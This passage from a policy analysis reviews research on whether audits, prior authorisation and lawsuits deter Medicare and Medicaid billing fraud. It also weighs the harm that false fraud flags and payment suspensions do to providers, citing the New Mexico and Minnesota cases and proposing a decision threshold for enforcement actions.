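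The four firms each covered a separate region, and some audited far more than others. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared hospitals within 100 miles of a regional border with their neighbours on the other side, before and after 2011. At one such border, auditors checked 1.44% of admissions at an Oklahoma hospital and an average of 5.42% at its neighbours in Kansas. Auditors might have targeted hospitals whose admissions were already changing, so Shi used the audit rate at other hospitals in the same state to predict each hospital's rate.

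For every extra percentage point of admissions audited in 2011, hospitals admitted 1.9% fewer Medicare patients by 2012. Stays of up to two days, policymakers' main concern, fell by 4.6%, while longer stays did not change significantly. Admissions did not recover in 2014 and 2015, even though auditing had slowed sharply.

Most of the savings came from avoided hospital stays. Through 2015, raising a hospital's audit rate by one percentage point cost Medicare about $88,000. Medicare kept $232,000 in recovered payments and avoided about $1.85 million in later payments. The return per dollar spent was $2.64 from recoveries alone and about $24 in total. These figures account for a settlement in which Medicare gave back much of the money it had reclaimed. Without the settlement, the return would have been about $8 from recoveries alone and $29 in total.

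Hospitals changed partly by buying software. More heavily audited hospitals were more likely to install programs that tell staff, while they are treating a patient, whether an admission meets the insurer's rules. This may explain why the effect outlasted the audits. The effect took about two years to appear in full, which suggests that many of the unnecessary admissions were mistakes rather than deliberate fraud.

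In 2013, Medicare exempted stays that crossed two midnights from these audits. Patients who reached an emergency department just after midnight were then more likely to face an audit than those who arrived just before, because their stays were less likely to cross a second midnight. Florida hospitals admitted 0.7 percentage points fewer of the after-midnight patients and put 0.7 points more under "observation", a form of outpatient care in the hospital. Neither the share sent home nor the share who returned to a hospital within 30 days changed.

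So the audits moved some care into another billing category. Because Medicare also pays for observation, the net saving may be smaller than the fall in inpatient payments.

Shi's study is encouraging for the use of software to choose whom to audit, because audits changed hospitals' behaviour even though most found nothing. But it compares more audits with fewer, so it does not show how much a better algorithm for choosing targets would add. Hospitals are also unusually easy to deter because they have assets, expect to stay in business and spend money on the care they bill for, unlike a home care agency set up to invent visits.

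### Ambulance rides: approval first or prosecution later

Dialysis patients usually need treatment three times a week, and Medicare pays for an ambulance only if no other transport is safe. Some companies used ambulances for patients who could travel by other means. Non-emergency rides more than tripled between 2003 and 2014, while the number of patients with kidney failure rose by 54%.

*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compared two responses, prosecution and prior authorisation. The researchers found 43 criminal and 26 civil cases over such rides. Prior authorisation requires a company to document a patient's medical need before Medicare will pay for regular rides. Medicare introduced it in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina in December 2014, and in five more states and the District of Columbia in January 2016. Because the rule and the lawsuits reached different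 places at different times, the researchers could compare affected court districts with others.

Prior authorisation cut payments by 68% over the next two years, and the fall was immediate. After the first criminal case in a district, payments fell by about 19% and rides by 24%, though the drop in payments is only marginally significant. Civil cases had no significant effect. The researchers attribute the weak effect of lawsuits to companies' low chance of getting caught and their inability to pay large penalties.

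The study found no sign that prior authorisation harmed patients' health. The number of emergency rides did not change, so companies apparently did not get around the rule by relabelling routine trips as emergencies. Medicare had picked the first three states because their ride rates were high, which could have exaggerated the effect. But payments fell almost as much in the second group of states (66%, against 70% in the first).

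Prior authorisation requires every company to show that its regular passengers qualify, so it does not depend on detecting dishonest companies. Software that only refers suspects to investigators leaves a programme relying on investigation, the weaker approach. If flagged providers must instead supply proof before they are paid, they face something like prior authorisation. That spares other providers the paperwork but gives dishonest ones a reason to avoid being flagged.

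Analytics might have helped most here by flagging the service as a whole rather than individual companies. Anyone who compared the growth in rides with the growth in patients could have seen that Medicare needed a stricter rule. Eliason and colleagues estimate that Medicare would have saved $4.8 billion if it had introduced prior authorisation in 2003.

### Lawsuits against larger providers

Lawsuits look much more effective when the defendants are large. The False Claims Act lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examines four groups of successful Medicare suits, which together produced $1.9 billion in settlements. To estimate what Medicare would have spent without each group of suits, it uses a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of similar types of care that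 the suits did not affect.

Spending on the disputed care fell by $18.9 billion over five years, after subtracting any rise in spending on substitutes. That is about ten times the amount recovered in settlements, though the ratio varied widely between cases. Because the study covers some of the largest successful suits, an ordinary case would probably deter much less.

The pattern also appears in hospital admissions. *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement* (Howard and Leder-Luis, 2026) examines lawsuits that accused hospitals of admitting too many patients from emergency departments. The suits lowered admission rates by 3.6 percentage points and saved Medicare an estimated $1.3 billion over five years, without raising death rates.

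Whistleblowers often have inside knowledge of what a provider did and why, which claims data lack. Software could flag more targets for such suits, but these results don't show that a flag without that evidence would deter anyone. *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025) reviews this research and concludes that civil suits can strongly deter large providers but are largely ineffective against small firms, where prevention works better. Much of the suspect billing in Medicaid home care and transport comes from small firms, so flags are probably more useful there before payment than after.

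### The evidence from Medicaid

Perez and Wing (2019), in *Should We Do More To Police Medicaid Fraud?*, provide more direct evidence on Medicaid, but only for hospitals. They tested whether hospitals changed how they treated Medicaid patients when a state's Medicaid Fraud Control Unit (MFCU) received more money. These units often choose targets whose billing is unusual for their state, so the study is about as close as this research comes to testing software that picks suspects.

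The researchers looked at illnesses that investigators consider prone to overbilling, such as pneumonia and diabetes. They compared these with conditions that are hard to fake, such as childbirth and organ transplants, and with others of similar cost and frequency. The hospital data covered up to 36 states from 2006 to 2014.

An extra $1 million for a unit led to about 52 more cases, nine more indictments and two to three more convictions or settlements. But hospitals did not substantially change how long they kept patients or how much they charged. In one comparison, a 1% rise in funding was associated with 0.28% fewer stays for the suspect illnesses. The other comparison did not show this, so the evidence of deterrence is weak.

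Perez and Wing also point out that an investigation is costly even for an innocent hospital, so hospitals could avoid legitimate treatments that look suspicious. They found little sign of this either. Hospitals may not notice changes in a fraud unit's budget, which are much less visible to them than a letter demanding repayment.

In an earlier, more positive study, David Becker, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that stronger state enforcement in the 1990s lowered some hospitals' bills for Medicare patients without harming the patients' health. The two studies cover different patients and periods, so both could be right. Neither includes personal care, where fraud convictions are most common.

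None of these studies tests AI in Medicaid. A Chinese study, *Behavioral Responses and Optimization of Hospital Medical Consumables Auditing* (2025), comes closer to the technology by using hospital data to examine responses to automated insurance checks on medical supplies. It warns that costs may shift elsewhere. The study uses an interrupted time series, which compares trends before and after a change. Without a comparison group, this method cannot separate the effects of the checks from those of other changes that happened at the same time.

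### Why Medicaid's error rate cannot settle the question

The official improper payment rate may not fall even where software works, because pandemic-era eligibility rules and missing documents move the national rate far more than billing errors do. If software halved the $1.08 billion in fee-for-service errors other than missing records, the rate would fall by 0.09 percentage points ($0.54 billion ÷ $611 billion), well within the margin of error of about ±0.39 points.

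Because states take turns being measured, only about a third of that 0.09-point fall would appear in the first year. Each state gets results only every three years, and its sample may contain as few as 288 fee-for-service claims. If 1% of claims have billing errors, that sample would include about three errors. Halving the error rate would change the count by one or two, which could easily happen by chance.

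Deterring fraud could even raise the measured improper payment rate. If deterrence eliminated $10 billion in bills for visits that never happened but whose paperwork had satisfied the auditors, measured improper payments would stay the same while total spending fell to $601 billion. The rate would then rise from 6.12% to 6.22%.

### A test that could settle it

A state could test whether automated checks change billing by randomly assigning providers to different kinds of review. Randomly assigning individual claims would show how many flags are correct but could miss changes in billing, because a provider decides how to bill based on all the scrutiny it faces. The test also needs to separate the effect of the software from the effect of having more reviewers.

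Suppose a state divides 900 home care agencies into three groups of 300. The first gets the usual checks. The second also gets extra prepayment reviews of randomly chosen claims. The third gets the same number of extra reviews, but the software chooses the claims. After a year, reviewers who don't know which group an agency belongs to read a random sample of claims from each group, including claims the software did not flag. The results here are invented:

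| Group | Monthly payments per agency | Share improper | Improper payments | Proper payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual checks | $100,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Extra reviews, random choice | $97,000 | 8% | $7,760 | $89,240 |
| Extra reviews, chosen by software | $92,000 | 5% | $4,600 | $87,400 |

Payments were $8,000 lower in the software group than under the usual checks, but the software did not cause all of that difference. Compared with random reviews, it reduced improper payments by $3,160 and proper payments by $1,840. The drop in proper payments may mean that some patients lost care.

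Reviewers would have to read about 1,050 claims per group to reliably tell 8% from 5%, and perhaps twice as many because claims from the same agency tend to be similar. That is a lot of work for one state, but far less than the national audit requires.

The state would also need to track:

- the same patients' care from all providers, to see whether billing moved elsewhere
- the agencies' billing for other services, and new companies with the same owners
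- hospital visits and missed care, to detect harm to patients
- the cost of the software, reviews and appeals, including what providers spend on them

Agencies in the first group might hear about the reviews and become more careful, which would make the software look less effective. Assigning whole counties would reduce this problem but require a larger test.

A staggered rollout is easier to organise. Minnesota, for example, could have introduced Optum's checks for two of its 14 high-risk services each quarter, in random order, and compared the checked services with those still waiting. The main danger is displacement, where providers switch their billing to services without the checks. If this raises billing by $4 million in the unchecked services while billing falls by $10 million in the checked ones, the comparison shows an effect of $14 million, but the state has saved only $6 million.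 Evaluators would have to look at total spending as well as the difference between services.

### Why agencies seldom run such tests

After a scandal, officials want to check everything at once. Minnesota started with all 14 services, and CMS launched its Fraud Prevention System (FPS) nationwide. Leaving some suspects unchecked as a comparison group is hard to defend if one of them is later found to be stealing. Reviewing unflagged claims also takes staff away from cases more likely to recover money.

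Agencies get little credit for measuring deterrence. Shi notes that policymakers judged the hospital audits only by recovered payments and so missed most of the benefit. A proper test could also show that an expensive tool does no better than random reviews, and neither the vendor nor the officials who bought it would welcome that result.

A state could send the most blatant cases straight to investigators and hold the lottery only among the remaining suspects. Some of them go unchecked anyway when software produces more flags than reviewers can handle. Choosing among similar flags at random would let the state compare the billing of checked and unchecked providers at little extra cost.

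## What do false alarms cost providers and patients?

A false alarm takes up state reviewers' time, and it can also put an honest provider out of business and leave patients without carers. The harm depends mostly on what the state does after the flag, which can range from requesting a few records to stopping all payments.

### From a flag to a suspension

Suppose software wrongly flags a home care agency whose patients need unusually long visits. The state holds the agency's claims and asks for care plans and timesheets. Minnesota has 30 days to pay or deny a simple claim and 90 days for a complex one, which includes any claim with attachments, according to the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Fighting fraud, waste and abuse*.

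If the billing still looks suspicious, federal rules require a preliminary investigation. The state must then decide whether it has a "credible allegation of fraud". The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Medicaid Payment Suspension Fact Sheet* (2017) quotes the federal definition, which allows the allegation to come from any source, including "claims data mining". But the state must verify the allegation and weigh the evidence case by case, so an unchecked flag should not be enough. The definition sets no minimum probability of fraud.

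Once the state finds an allegation credible, it must suspend all Medicaid payments to the provider unless it has good cause not to. The table follows the federal rules as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that publishes regulations.

| Stage | Notice to the provider | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | None required | None |
| Suspension | Within 5 days after it starts, or up to 90 days if law enforcement asks for a delay | None; it ends with the investigation or court case |
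| Referral to the fraud unit | None required | Next business day after the suspension |
| Written evidence from the provider | The suspension notice must explain this right | None for the state's answer |
| Appeal | The notice must describe the state's process | Depends on state law |

The notice need only describe the allegations in general terms. If the fraud unit declines the case, the state must resume payments unless it has other legal grounds to withhold them or another law enforcement agency takes over. If the unit accepts, the suspension can last through the investigation and any prosecution. The state must ask every three months whether the investigation is still open.

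Wisconsin sends a case to its fraud unit first, gets an answer within five business days and suspends payments only if the unit accepts the case. A prosecutor can therefore reject a weak case before the provider loses any income.

The good-cause exceptions give states a fair amount of discretion. A state can keep paying a provider that is the only source of an essential specialised service in a community, or that serves many patients in an area short of medical care. It can also keep paying if the provider submits convincing written evidence, if another remedy would protect the money better, or if suspension is not in Medicaid's interests. If the allegation concerns only one type of claim or one part of the business, the state can limit the suspension to those payments.

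The financial incentives favour suspension, though. A state that fails to suspend payments when it should loses the federal share of what it pays that provider, unless it has documented good cause not to suspend. If the federal share is 60%, a state that keeps paying an agency $100,000 a month risks losing $60,000 a month. The suspension rule contains no matching penalty for suspending an honest agency and does not require interest or compensation when payments resume.

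### New Mexico in 2013

In June 2013, New Mexico's Human Services Department suspended payments to 15 non-profit providers of mental health and addiction treatment. An audit by the consulting firm Public Consulting Group (PCG) had estimated that they overbilled by about $36 million. PCG extrapolated from 150 randomly sampled claims, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New Mexico clears 10 behavioral health providers of fraud accusations*. The allegations also drew on an audit by OptumHealth, a sister business of Minnesota's contractor. The case therefore provides evidence about acting on a statistical estimate before investigating it, but little about machine learning.

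PCG reported that its review of case files had not found what it would consider credible allegations of fraud (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2013). The state auditor later found that program integrity staff at the New Mexico Human Services Department had signed all 15 referrals to the fraud unit without doing the preliminary investigation that the department's procedures required, according to the department's *HSD Audit Statement*.

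The New Mexico Attorney General (2016) found no pattern of fraud and about $1.16 million in overbilling, 3% of the original figure. By then almost three years had passed. The department disagreed with the decision not to prosecute and still said the providers had misspent a significant amount of public money.

The 15 providers had served about 30,000 people. The state brought in five Arizona companies to take over most of the work. By April 2016, the large majority of the original providers had gone out of business, two of the five replacements had left and another was about to, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Investigation of Purged Behavioral Health Nonprofits in NM Concludes No Fraud Found* (2016). Senator Udall's office said that hundreds of people had lost their jobs and that the episode had wasted $28.8 million.

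In 2019 the state agreed to a $10 million settlement with five of the providers (Associated Press, 2019). According to the agreement, the state froze the payments without credible allegations of fraud, providers closed, and patients lost services. Because a settlement is negotiated, it's weaker evidence than the attorney general's investigation, but the two are consistent on the main point. Neither shows how many patients went without treatment or what happened to them.

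### Minnesota's payment delays

When Minnesota announced prepayment review for 14 services in October 2025, an official said that claims without problems would "still be paid within the normal claims cycle", according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *State halts payments in 14 Medicaid programs over fraud, orders audit*. By late November, Minnesota DHS was telling providers it might pause payments for up to 90 days. On December 30 it stopped all payments for the 14 services, including those for claims that did not look suspicious.

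Payments began to resume in mid-January. Minnesota Reformer's *DHS abruptly delayed all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services* (2026) reported that claims submitted on December 24 and 25 missed that round of payments because of an early deadline that nobody had told providers about. An association of residential providers said these claims made up roughly 40% of the December claims.

Many home care agencies had little cash to fall back on. AM Home Healthcare in St. Paul, which has 45 clients, paid one payroll from its reserves and could not cover the next. Some aides stopped coming to work, and the owner tried to look after clients himself. Heartland PCA in Duluth had 400 clients, 450 employees and a payroll of about $400,000 every two weeks. It closed for good, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Fraud concerns delay funding for above-board home care providers* (2026). Another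 owner mortgaged a house to pay staff.

These reports cover individual providers, and nobody has published a count of closures or missed visits. Heartland's chief executive blamed the delay, but the company may have had other problems too. The delay also affected all providers, so a more accurate model would not have prevented it. Still, the case shows how little time a legitimate agency may have to prove its billing is proper once payments stop.

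DHS described the delay as a one-time effect of the new review schedule. It aims to release suspended claims in the next payment cycle if Optum hasn't flagged them. It said it couldn't speed up payments to individual providers. According to Connolly, DHS has since added weekly online meetings with providers, video guides and a panel to check its messages before they go out. DHS now contacts county leaders before it withholds payments from a residential care provider, so that the counties can arrange other care for the residents.

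A second disruption came when DHS re-examined the enrolment of high-risk providers, a process that did not depend on software flags. DHS terminated Pine River Group Home at the May 31 deadline, although the home had been waiting since March for DHS to review its paperwork, according to KAXE's *MN resumes payments to most Medicaid providers cut off in anti-fraud effort* (2026). Citing continuity of care, DHS then agreed to lift the payment suspension for providers that had appealed by June 9, according to the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Information about payment suspension lift for providers* (2026). Owners with several locations had to file a separate appeal for each. Hoggard (2026) reported in *MN Medicaid providers in limbo after rapid revalidation process* that thousands of providers were still in limbo on July 1.

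Targeted suspensions are a better guide to the harm from false alarms, but data on their outcomes are missing. Minnesota DHS says that in ten months it stopped payments to about 600 providers and referred them for criminal investigation. The share that investigators eventually clear would show how often the state was wrong.

### What billing disputes cost doctors

Most disputes over claims never lead to a suspension, but they still cost money. Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues estimate in *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away* that doctors lose 18% of their Medicaid revenue to billing problems, compared with 4.7% for Medicare and 2.4% for commercial insurance. The estimate combines uncollected payments with the cost of disputing claims.

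The study follows denials and resubmissions for about 90 million visits from 2013 to 2015. Medicaid initially refused to pay for at least one service on 25% of claims. Optum's *Avoidable claim denials* reports initial denial rates of 7.3% for Medicare and 4.8% for commercial insurers, and calls improper denials "a tax on provider revenue".

Dunn and colleagues compared similar doctors under different states' billing systems by studying doctors who moved between states and practices that worked in more than one. They found that doctors refuse Medicaid patients more often where billing is harder, and that billing difficulty explains as much of this variation as payment rates do.

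A hypothetical doctor might receive $80 for a Medicaid visit and $100 for the same visit from a commercial insurer. After average losses, the Medicaid visit is worth $65.60 and the commercial one $97.60. Medicaid's effective payment falls from 80% of the commercial payment to 67%, even though the official rates stay the same.

The 18% loss covers every kind of billing problem, including correct denials, and the data predate the current tools, so the figure is not an estimate of the harm from fraud software. But a false alarm that leads to a records request adds the same kind of cost, so a state could save money on improper claims and lose some of the doctors who treat Medicaid patients.

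### Do flags fall unevenly?

The argument that false alarms fall more heavily on some providers is strongest for those with unusually sick patients. Peer comparison tends to flag them for the extra care their patients need. Some of the top suspects in the Medicaid dental study also had innocent explanations. Adding measures of patients' health to a model should reduce these false alarms, but claims record disability and family support poorly.

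Small providers can also stand out by chance. Suppose an agency's patients typically need 18 hours of care a week, with a standard deviation of 10 hours between patients, and software flags any agency that averages more than 30. An honest agency with 100 patients will almost never be flagged. One with four patients has nearly a 1% chance, because one or two severely disabled patients can raise its average that much. New agencies face a similar problem with models that look for spikes, since going from two patients to ten is a fivefold increase. But scores weighted by money rank large providers higher, so being small could raise or lower a provider's overall chance of being flagged.

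A delay of the same length also hurts a small firm more. A provider association told a newspaper columnist that one member had more than $200,000 in claims under review, which left it $170,000 short of payroll. The member's bank needed three weeks to arrange a loan, according to Perry in *Trusted providers are being unfairly swept up in Minnesota’s fraud crackdown*.

Evidence about immigrant-run providers is much thinner, and there appears to be no published comparison of how often software flags their businesses and those of other providers. President Donald Trump has used the Minnesota cases to attack the state's Somali-American community. In February 2026, CMS asked for views on requiring citizenship or permanent residency for anyone who owns at least 5% of a Medicare provider, according to PolicyRisk's *CMS Wants Ideas to CRUSH Sneaky Healthcare Scams in Medicare* (2026). That requirement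 would explicitly exclude some immigrant owners, whether or not software flagged them.

A state's choice of which services to screen could introduce bias before any model runs. If immigrants own a large share of the firms in those services, immigrant owners will face more false flags even if the software treats every firm it screens the same way.

To learn whether false alarms affect one group of providers more than another, a state would need to compare how often the software flags honest providers in each group. Overall flag rates would not be enough, because fraud may be more common in one group. If the software flags 20 of 200 honest small agencies and four of 200 honest large ones, the false positive rates are 10% and 2%, so an honest small agency is five times as likely to be flagged. To identify the honest providers, the state would also have to review some that the software did not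 flag.

### Secrecy

Disclosing detailed flagging rules would help fraudsters stay just below the limits. But providers can't show that a flag is wrong without knowing what triggered it.

In New Mexico, neither the public nor the accused providers could see the audit for months after the suspensions, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Due Process Rights for Nonprofits* (2014). The attorney general said releasing it would compromise criminal investigations. KUNM's *Balderas Releases 2013 Health Audit, With Redactions* (2015) reported that his successor published most of it in January 2015, about 19 months after the payments stopped. After prosecutors cleared one provider, its head said the organization still had not seen the evidence of overbilling and so could not "intelligently defend" itself.

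Minnesota's redactions also protect Optum's commercial interests. The company's report on the 14 services carries a notice that it contains trade secrets. *Heavily redacted audit finds Minnesota Medicaid had widespread vulnerabilities* (Koch, 2026) reports that legislators from both parties objected to the redactions. One pointed out that if many of the weaknesses are in state policy, the legislature may need to change the law to fix them.

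A state could explain its decisions while keeping its detection methods secret. It could tell the home care agency which visits it doubts and which records would settle the matter, without revealing that the software flags anyone above 30 hours. This would reveal little to an agency that invents visits, since it already knows which ones are fake. The state may have to delay an explanation that would expose a witness or let someone destroy evidence.

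### The case for acting quickly

CMS officials argue that too much caution also does harm. Jeneen Iwugo, who runs the agency's program integrity centre, said that staff used to act only when they were "absolutely sure", which meant interviewing patients and collecting medical records. By then, she said, the "money is long gone" (Guidehouse's *How CMS is using AI to stop healthcare fraud*). Medicare's poor record on collecting debts supports her claim.

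Fraud can also hurt patients directly. An unqualified provider may give bad care, and false claims can put wrong information into medical records, as Deseret News (2026) points out. A patient whose aide never comes gains nothing from uninterrupted payments to the agency. Minnesota DHS says that where it recently withheld payments to residential providers, residents were largely not getting the services they needed. If so, stopping the payments took little care away from them, although they still needed somewhere to live.

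Iwugo also acknowledged that stopping payments to legitimate providers could seriously disrupt them, and said her team restores payments quickly after a mistake. CMS has not published how often these mistakes happen or how long it takes to restore payments. Even two weeks can be too long for a provider with no reserves.

CMS imposed 537 payment suspensions in Medicare in 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Exclusion Authority*. In October 2026, it hoped to quadruple provider suspensions within six months (Robles, 2026, *CMS hopes to quadruple provider suspensions over next 6 months, official says*). CMS is also gaining the power to exclude providers from federal health programmes, without clear rules on how they could challenge a decision, according to KFF Health News' *CMS' Authority To Kick Providers Out Of Medicare And Medicaid* (2026). If CMS has already dealt with its clearest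 cases, the additional suspensions will rest on weaker evidence and more of them will be mistakes.

### Where to set the threshold

How sure a state should be depends on what it plans to do. Let B be the loss an action prevents if the provider is fraudulent, H the harm it does if the provider is honest, and C the cost of the review. If p is the probability of fraud, the action is worthwhile on average when:

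p × B > (1 − p) × H + C

Rearranged, the lowest probability that justifies the action is:

p = (H + C) ÷ (B + H)

Here are three possible actions against an agency that bills $100,000 a month, with invented amounts:

| Action | Loss prevented (B) | Harm if wrong (H) | Review cost (C) | Minimum probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for records on a few claims | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 18% |
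| Hold all claims for two weeks | $40,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | 24% |
| Suspend payments for six months | $300,000 | $900,000 | $20,000 | 77% |

The suspension has a high threshold because it could close an honest agency and leave its patients without care. In the earlier example of rare fraud, 14% of the weaker model's flags were correct, compared with 62% of the better model's. At 14%, the average flag would not justify even a request for records, so the state should look only at the highest scores. At 62%, the state could request records or hold claims for two weeks, but the average flag would still not justify a suspension.

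Checking the records can close that gap. Suppose 80% of fraudulent agencies and 10% of honest ones fail the check. Of 100 agencies flagged by the better model, about 50 fraudulent and four honest ones would fail. About 93% of the failing agencies would therefore be fraudulent, which is enough to suspend payments. With the weaker model, only 57% would be, and the state would need more evidence, such as interviews with patients.

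The threshold also changes with the provider. If the agency is the only one in its county and closing it would do $2.4 million of harm, the state should be 90% sure before suspending payments. The good-cause exceptions serve the same purpose. If an equipment supplier suddenly bills $10 million for products nobody ordered, and a mistaken suspension would do $500,000 of harm, being 5% sure would be enough. The harm to patients is the hardest amount to estimate, and people who agree on every probability may still disagree about how much a missed week of care should count.

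Reviewer capacity also limits how many agencies' claims a state should hold. Suppose reviewers can check 100 flagged agencies every two weeks, but the software flags 500 in that time and the state holds all their claims. After four weeks, 800 agencies are waiting. Checking them would take 16 weeks, which is longer than Minnesota's 90-day limit, and each extra week does more harm to the honest agencies. The state would do better to hold the claims of the 100 most suspicious agencies in each two-week period, pay the others on time and check a sample of them afterwards.
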